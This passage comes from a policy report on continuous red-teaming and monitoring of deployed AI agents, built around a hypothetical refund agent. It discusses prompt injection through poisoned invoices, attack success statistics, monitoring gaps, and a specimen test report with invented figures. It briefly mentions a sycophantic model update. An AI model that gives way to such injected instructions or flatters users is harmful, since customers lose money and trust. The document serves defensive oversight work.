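With the test in place, the system accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of them increased errors on past cases that the test had not used. The comparison system accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in recent work, including 309 harmful ones. In 49 of 90 runs, it ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. In one set-up it missed 79.7% on average, while its false-alarm rate looked ideal. A supervisor who monitored only complaints from wrongly flagged customers would have seen steady improvement.

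When the rule change was most drastic, however, the test blocked the correct fix in half of the runs because the fix broke slightly too many old cases. The simulation used invented data and simple programs in place of language models, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how well it would work for a real agent. It also included no attackers. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the method gives no protection when a provider updates a hosted model underneath the frozen harness.

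### NIST's list of unsolved problems

If the campsite agency or the bank turned to NIST for a method of monitoring its agent, it would not find one in the March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues. The report maps problems and sets no method. CAISI, the NIST centre behind it, held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. (The centre now has a new name, and recent federal documents say "super intelligence" for AI, so a search for later guidance under the old terms may miss some of it.)

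Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The last column applies them to the campsite agency.

| Category | What it measures | For the campsite refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are the refunds correct? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Does it slow down on holiday weekends? |
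| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do clerks approve whatever it suggests? |
| Security | Where attack or misuse could succeed | Do poisoned invoices work? |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws, rules and policies | Does it keep the records the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Do some groups of campers lose out? |

Detecting drift is hard partly because it requires knowing the right answers. The agency can tell that refund errors have doubled only if it knows the earlier error rate and has checked a sample of recent refunds by hand. According to the literature, such checked answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Workshop participants also wanted agreed thresholds for when a change in performance should prompt a review.

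Logs are another weak point. The agent's model, payment tool and mailbox may run on different companies' computers, with each company keeping its own logs. To trace one wrong refund, an investigator would have to match all three sets of logs, and privacy law or a contract may prevent a company from sharing its set.

Participants said that vendors would not build monitoring until customers were willing to pay for it, and that companies had little reason to report incidents. One complained that outside evaluations were "often one-off events". Cost came up repeatedly, especially for agents that work on long tasks and for checks that need a person. Some organisations may therefore avoid monitoring altogether, while those without enough AI experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident.

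Participants did not agree on how often to monitor. They asked whether a date or an event should trigger a new evaluation, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A further question in the literature is when it is safe to stop. For attacks, the formula for detection delay at least shows how a given interval affects the time to detection, but the agency would still have to decide how many days of undetected theft it could tolerate.

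The findings record what practitioners found difficult but don't measure how common or serious each problem is. CAISI worked from workshop notes, not recordings, and reviewed papers released by June 2025, before most of the agents in this comparison existed. The list is still useful to buyers, who can ask vendors how they have dealt with each problem.

### Attacks on agents in federal rules

None of these federal regimes requires anyone to attack a deployed AI agent repeatedly. FedRAMP's yearly penetration test comes closest. An assessor could include poisoned invoices in it, but a test focused on passwords, servers and network connections could meet the requirement without them. The 20x checks are far more frequent, but they mostly examine how the vendor has configured its systems.

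A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets separate rules for agencies' own use of AI. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they use it and monitor it afterwards, including for security problems. The memorandum doesn't prescribe adversarial tests, and an agent that refunds campsite bookings probably isn't high-impact. The bank guidance excludes agents, NIST's report imposes no duties, and the FDA has so far suggested prompt-injection tests for medical devices only in a discussion paper.

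The campsite agency can still demand such tests as a customer. Its contract could require outside testers to attack the agent every quarter and after each model change, and could let the agency cut the refund limit to zero if too many attacks succeed. A small agency might struggle to get those terms from a large vendor, but GSA, which buys for the whole government, would have a much better chance.

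## What a report on continuous testing should contain

Suppose the campsite agency gets the contract it wants, and outside testers attack the vendor's refund agent every quarter. The vendor reports that the agent blocked 95% of attacks. That number is of little use to the agency, because the attacks might be a year old, the vendor might have replaced the agent since the test, and one kind of attack among the 5% that succeeded might work nearly every time.

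No reporting standard seems to exist for repeated attacks on a deployed agent, but several proposals cover parts of the problem. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with new models. The criteria are for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and the team warns that they are not sufficient for red teaming. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test, such as who the testers were, what access they had and who paid them. Srivastava's evidence register records which configuration a result applies to and when someone has to review it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced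 agents.

Staufer and colleagues found large gaps in 20 reports on leading AI systems, published between October 2023 and February 2025. Seven specified what access or resources the testers had. Three gave some information about how the company had chosen the testers, the testers' contracts or their conflicts of interest, mostly about people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None stated what would make its results obsolete. Practice may have improved since then, but without that information a buyer can't tell when to stop relying on a report.

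### Where the proposals disagree

Under STREAM, a report should give the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. Srivastava's register also covers the prompts, tools, permissions, memory and monitoring. The longer list is better for the refund agent, because raising the refund limit from $100 to $1,000 lets a thief steal more even if the model stays the same.

STREAM has no field for expiry, which is understandable in a report on a single release. Audit Cards calls for a list of conditions that would make the findings obsolete, such as further training or a new use. Srivastava also wants a review date, and doesn't let an authorisation outlast the evidence it depends on. A report on an agent in use needs both a review date and a list of conditions, because attackers can improve without causing anything the vendor would notice.

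The proposals also differ on whether a report should only describe a test or also determine what follows from the results. STREAM asks developers to state which scores would be worrying and whether they chose those scores before the test, but a developer that admits to choosing them afterwards can still comply. Similarly, under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for that item. Srivastava's stricter rule requires the company to fix its maximum failure rate in advance and lets it claim success only if the upper end of the statistical range for the failure rate is no higher than that maximum. In Srivastava's invented refund example, none of the first 25 forced attempts ended in a payment, but the upper end of the range was still 13.7%, above the agreed 10%, so the claim stayed "unresolved". A vendor that uses test results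 to sell an agent should accept the stricter rule.

The biggest disagreement is over what counts as an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take. They treat prompt injection as an instruction from an attacker, so a successful attack using a poisoned invoice would not normally count. This definition suits guidance about agents that break out of tests by themselves, but a vendor using it in a quarterly report could truthfully state that it had no control incidents while attackers were stealing money from its customers. The report needs a separate count of successful attacks. It would also be useful to apply the agencies' near-miss category to attacks, for example when the payment server stops a refund that the agent has already agreed to pay.

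### A specimen report for one quarter

The sample report below covers the vendor's standard refund agent, and every number in it is invented. In March the vendor committed to the claim that no more than 3% of new attacks would get the agent to request a refund that the policy forbids.

| Field | Entry for April to June (invented) | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Fixed model snapshot, prompt 14, three tools, memory on, $100 limit, with a hash of the whole set-up | Applying the result to an agent with different tools or limits |
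| Dates | Test 1–3 June, retest 22–23 June, report 30 June | Treating an old result as current |
| Testers and access | Two people from a company the vendor chose and pays; they had the prompt and saw every reply | Mistaking an easy test for a hard one |
| Attack sources | 600 new attempts: 400 written for this agent, 160 adapted from competitions, 40 using a technique published on 12 May. Also 400 fixed attacks | Taking resistance to old attacks for resistance to current ones |
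| Attempts allowed | Up to 40 per technique, revised after each reply | Comparing one try with forty |
| Unit of success | One attempt that gets the agent to request a forbidden refund | Comparing attempts with sessions or scenarios |
| Result and uncertainty | 30 of 600 new attempts, or 5% (95% range 3.4% to 7.1%) | Mistaking luck for a real difference |
| Severity | The payment server stopped 21 of the 30; nine paid out to test cards, at most $96 each | Counting a blocked request as a theft |
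| Coverage and gaps | Not tested: delayed attacks through memory, customers' own tools, languages other than English | Reading "not tested" as "safe" |
| Time to detect and fix | Found 2 June, 21 days after publication; clerks approve refunds over $20 from 4 June; new filter 19 June | Assuming customers were protected all quarter |
| Retest | None of the 40 original wordings worked; 3 of 100 new variants did | Trusting a repair that stops only the original wording |
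| Changes since last report | None before the June test; the clerks' approvals and the filter came afterwards | Blaming the agent for an attacker's progress |
| Expiry | 30 September, or sooner if the model, a tool or a permission changes | Relying on the report indefinitely |

The 5% average is a poor measure of what a thief could do to a shop. Of the 30 successes, 24 came from the 40 attempts that used the newly published technique, a success rate of 60%. A thief who had read about that technique would have no reason to try anything else. The report should give the success rate of the best technique alongside the average. Neither STREAM's checklist nor Srivastava's register has a field for the best technique's success rate or for the share of attacks that are new.

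The statistical range is also too narrow. The testers' 600 attempts used only 60 techniques, four of which worked, and different wordings of one technique tend to succeed or fail together. Counting techniques instead of attempts gives a range of 2% to 16%.

Even the bottom of the narrower range is above 3%, so the vendor has to mark its claim as refuted. The retest doesn't restore it. Three successes in 100 gives a range of 0.6% to 8.5%, so the claim is now unresolved, and clerks should keep approving refunds over $20 until a larger test settles the matter. (The variants all used the agent's worst known weakness, so they were harder than a typical set of new attacks.)

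The labels "unresolved" and "not tested" are easy to lose when somebody condenses a report to one page. Levy and Berger's prototype auditor separates confirmed findings, reproducible risks, unknowns and checks that don't apply, and it is supposed to mark anything it can't inspect as unknown. A vendor should likewise mark memory attacks as unknown, because nobody tried them in June.

It would also be worth reporting how many legitimate refunds the agent wrongly refuses. If the new filter raised that number from 6 to 19 in every 1,000, customers would want to know that the extra security had led to more wrongful refusals. Another useful entry, taken from STREAM, is whether anyone disagreed significantly about what the results meant. The doubts of OpenAI's expert testers about the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have belonged in this entry.

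### Better attackers or a weaker agent?

The success rate of new attacks rose from 1% in the first quarter to 5% in the second, although the vendor had not changed the agent. To find out why, the testers also replay the same 400 attacks every quarter. The next table shows the hypothetical agent's results over a year.

| Quarter | Change before the test | Fixed attacks that worked (of 400) | New attacks that worked (of 600) |
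|---|---|---|---|
| First | First report | 4 (1.0%) | 6 (1.0%) |
| Second | None | 5 (1.3%) | 30 (5.0%) |
| Third | New filter | 2 (0.5%) | 9 (1.5%) |
| Fourth | Cheaper model | 24 (6.0%) | 33 (5.5%) |

In the second quarter the fixed attacks worked about as often as before, which suggests that the agent was no weaker and the attackers had improved. The attackers' results support this, because apart from the 40 attempts that used the published technique, 6 of 560 succeeded (1.1%), almost exactly the first quarter's rate.

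The last column looks much the same in the fourth quarter as in the second, but the fixed attacks now also work far more often because the cheaper model is easier to fool. The vendor could solve most of this problem by going back to the old model, which would not have helped in the second quarter.

Testers can also use the fixed set to check the vendor's statement that nothing changed, since a hosted model might have changed without the vendor knowing. With 400 attacks, they would probably notice a rise in the success rate from 1% to 5%, but would probably miss a rise to 1.5%.

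A fixed set of attacks can also mislead. Suppose the vendor connects a tool that reads customers' websites, and the new attacks exploit it. None of the old attacks involves a website, so the fixed set shows no change and the attackers appear to have improved, when the vendor has given them a new way in. The testers can avoid this mistake by also running the new attacks on a stored copy of the previous version. In the fourth quarter, for example, the 600 new attacks might succeed 10 times on the old version and 33 times on the new one, which would suggest that the cheaper model accounts for most of the successes. This comparison is possible only while the model's developer keeps the old snapshot available.

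The people who build the agent's filters should never see the fixed attacks. If they tune a filter to block those 400 texts, the rate will fall to zero however vulnerable the rest of the agent is. When the vendor repairs a fault, the testers should add the attack that exposed it to a separate set, so that results on the original 400 stay comparable from year to year.

### Who should see which results?

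Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie cyber incident reporting to public policy purposes. The same approach works for test results, because different readers have different decisions to make.

| Reader | Decision | What they should get | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether to trust the product | Version, dates, testers, success rates with ranges, gaps, and a count of all tests begun | Every quarter |
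| Customers | Whether to lower limits or switch the agent off | The public report, plus unfixed weaknesses in outline and temporary protections | Within days of discovery |
| Auditor | Whether the report is accurate | Everything, including attack texts and logs | During and after each test |
| Regulator | Whether to intervene | Real incidents, severe weaknesses still open after 90 days, and anything else on request | By the legal deadline, or at 90 days |

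Because the auditor has access to the details, the public version can omit some of them. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold sensitive information from its report if it shares that information with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms this in the report. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with particular outside organisations, which meets part of this condition.

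A test result and a theft should also reach the regulator by different routes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, distinguishes the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formally notifying a government body of an incident. The June test results belong in the exchange, while a real theft might require formal notice. Who must give that notice is less clear, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the same workshop, listed the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

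Publishing too early can do harm. If the vendor had announced on 3 June that a known technique fooled its agent 60% of the time, thieves would have had 16 days to use it before the new filter arrived. They wouldn't have needed the exact wording of the attack, since knowing which product to attack would have saved them most of the work.

But a vendor that can decide what to publish will be tempted to leave out its bad results. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Leaving out less serious results can also mislead the public. If attacks succeed 2% of the time, a round of 100 independent attempts has a 13% chance of producing no successes. A vendor that runs five such rounds has about a 51% chance of getting at least one perfect result to publish. The public therefore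 needs a count of all the tests begun. The vendor should register each test and its threshold with the auditor before the test starts, so that a missing result is obvious.

Delayed disclosure is a reasonable compromise. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The refund agent's customers would get a warning on 4 June, when they could still protect themselves, and the public would get the figures on 30 June, after the filter was in place. If there were no fix by then, the vendor could withhold the affected figures for up to 90 days from discovery, but would have to disclose in the public report that it was doing so.

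The usual practice assumes that a fix will eventually exist, but some prompt injections may never have one. A rule that allowed secrecy until the weakness was fixed could therefore allow it forever. After 90 days, the vendor should have to publish the attack's success rate and potential harm, whether or not it has fixed the weakness, while the auditor withholds the wording of attacks that still work. Some thieves will benefit from the announcement, but existing customers will have had almost three months to protect themselves, and prospective buyers need to know about the weakness.

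### Objections to making the reports compulsory

A vendor that has to publish its testers' success rate can lower it by hiring worse testers. Staufer and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to game audits. A regulator that fined the refund agent's vendor for the second-quarter rise to 5% would encourage this, because it would be punishing the vendor for choosing testers who read new research. Regulators and customers should instead judge vendors mainly on how quickly they protect customers and whether their repairs survive a retest. The agent would still have to run with reduced powers until the vendor met the 3% threshold. Requiring a minimum number of tester days would also make it harder to pass off token tests as serious ones.

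Concrete questions also help discourage empty answers. McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, with specific ones, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. They had five people score two existing reports to check whether the scores agreed, then clarified the criteria. But they acknowledge that a report on a highly flawed test can still meet their standard. Only an auditor who examines the attacks can catch that, so the objection is only partly answered.

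Small companies can reasonably object to the cost of reporting, and there is little evidence to answer them. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template and say a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. Staufer and colleagues concede that thorough reporting may be hard for small organisations. Srivastava lists as an untested hypothesis that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost, and none of the three gives a cost figure.

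Writing the report probably costs much less than running the attacks. If two testers each work six days a quarter at a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day, they cost $72,000 a year. A vendor with 200 customers could recover that by charging each of them $360. A shop that built its own agent would have to pay the full amount, which might be more than the agent saves. It could instead replay known attacks itself, hire outside testers once a year, and set the refund limit low enough that a successful attack would cost very little. Levy and Berger similarly recommend light checks for informal tools and stricter ones for agents that handle money or legal work. A compulsory scheme should exempt agents that can do little harm, whatever the size of the company, because a three-person firm can sell an agent that controls a million bank accounts.

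Testers' dependence on their clients is harder to address. The vendor in the specimen chose its testers and pays them, and they presumably want to be hired again next quarter. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that outside auditors' access to private models is voluntary, and that people mostly judge auditors informally, by their past work and reputation. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known research organisations. The critics ask why the companies don't use established security firms. Those firms would also depend on their clients, though a large firm could more easily afford to lose one.

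Disclosure alone won't make testers independent, but it lets a buyer give less weight to a report from a company that earns half its income from the vendor. Testers would be more independent if someone other than the vendor chose them. For example, the vendor could pay into a fund, and its largest customers or an insurer could pick the testers and replace them every two years. The testers should also send their results to the auditor and the vendor at the same time, so the vendor can't ask them to soften the findings first.

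Finally, constant testing may produce so many warnings that nobody reads them. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, a co-author of STREAM and the president of the evaluator METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers already rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing environments, because there is so much data to go through. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA warns against relying on AI systems alone.

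A quarterly report adds little to this load because it is infrequent and someone has already sorted the findings. Most of the noise comes from daily and weekly checks, and few of those need to reach a person immediately. In Levy and Berger's scheme, a failed check on a minor agent may only trigger a notice to its owner, while one on an important agent goes to an administrator and may lead to limits on the agent's use. Srivastava adds that every warning should have a named owner and a link to a specific harm, and that a team with more warnings than it can review must refer the problem to someone more senior. At the vendor, a poisoned invoice that the agent refused could wait for the next report, but one that led to a payment should reach someone immediately, even outside working hours.
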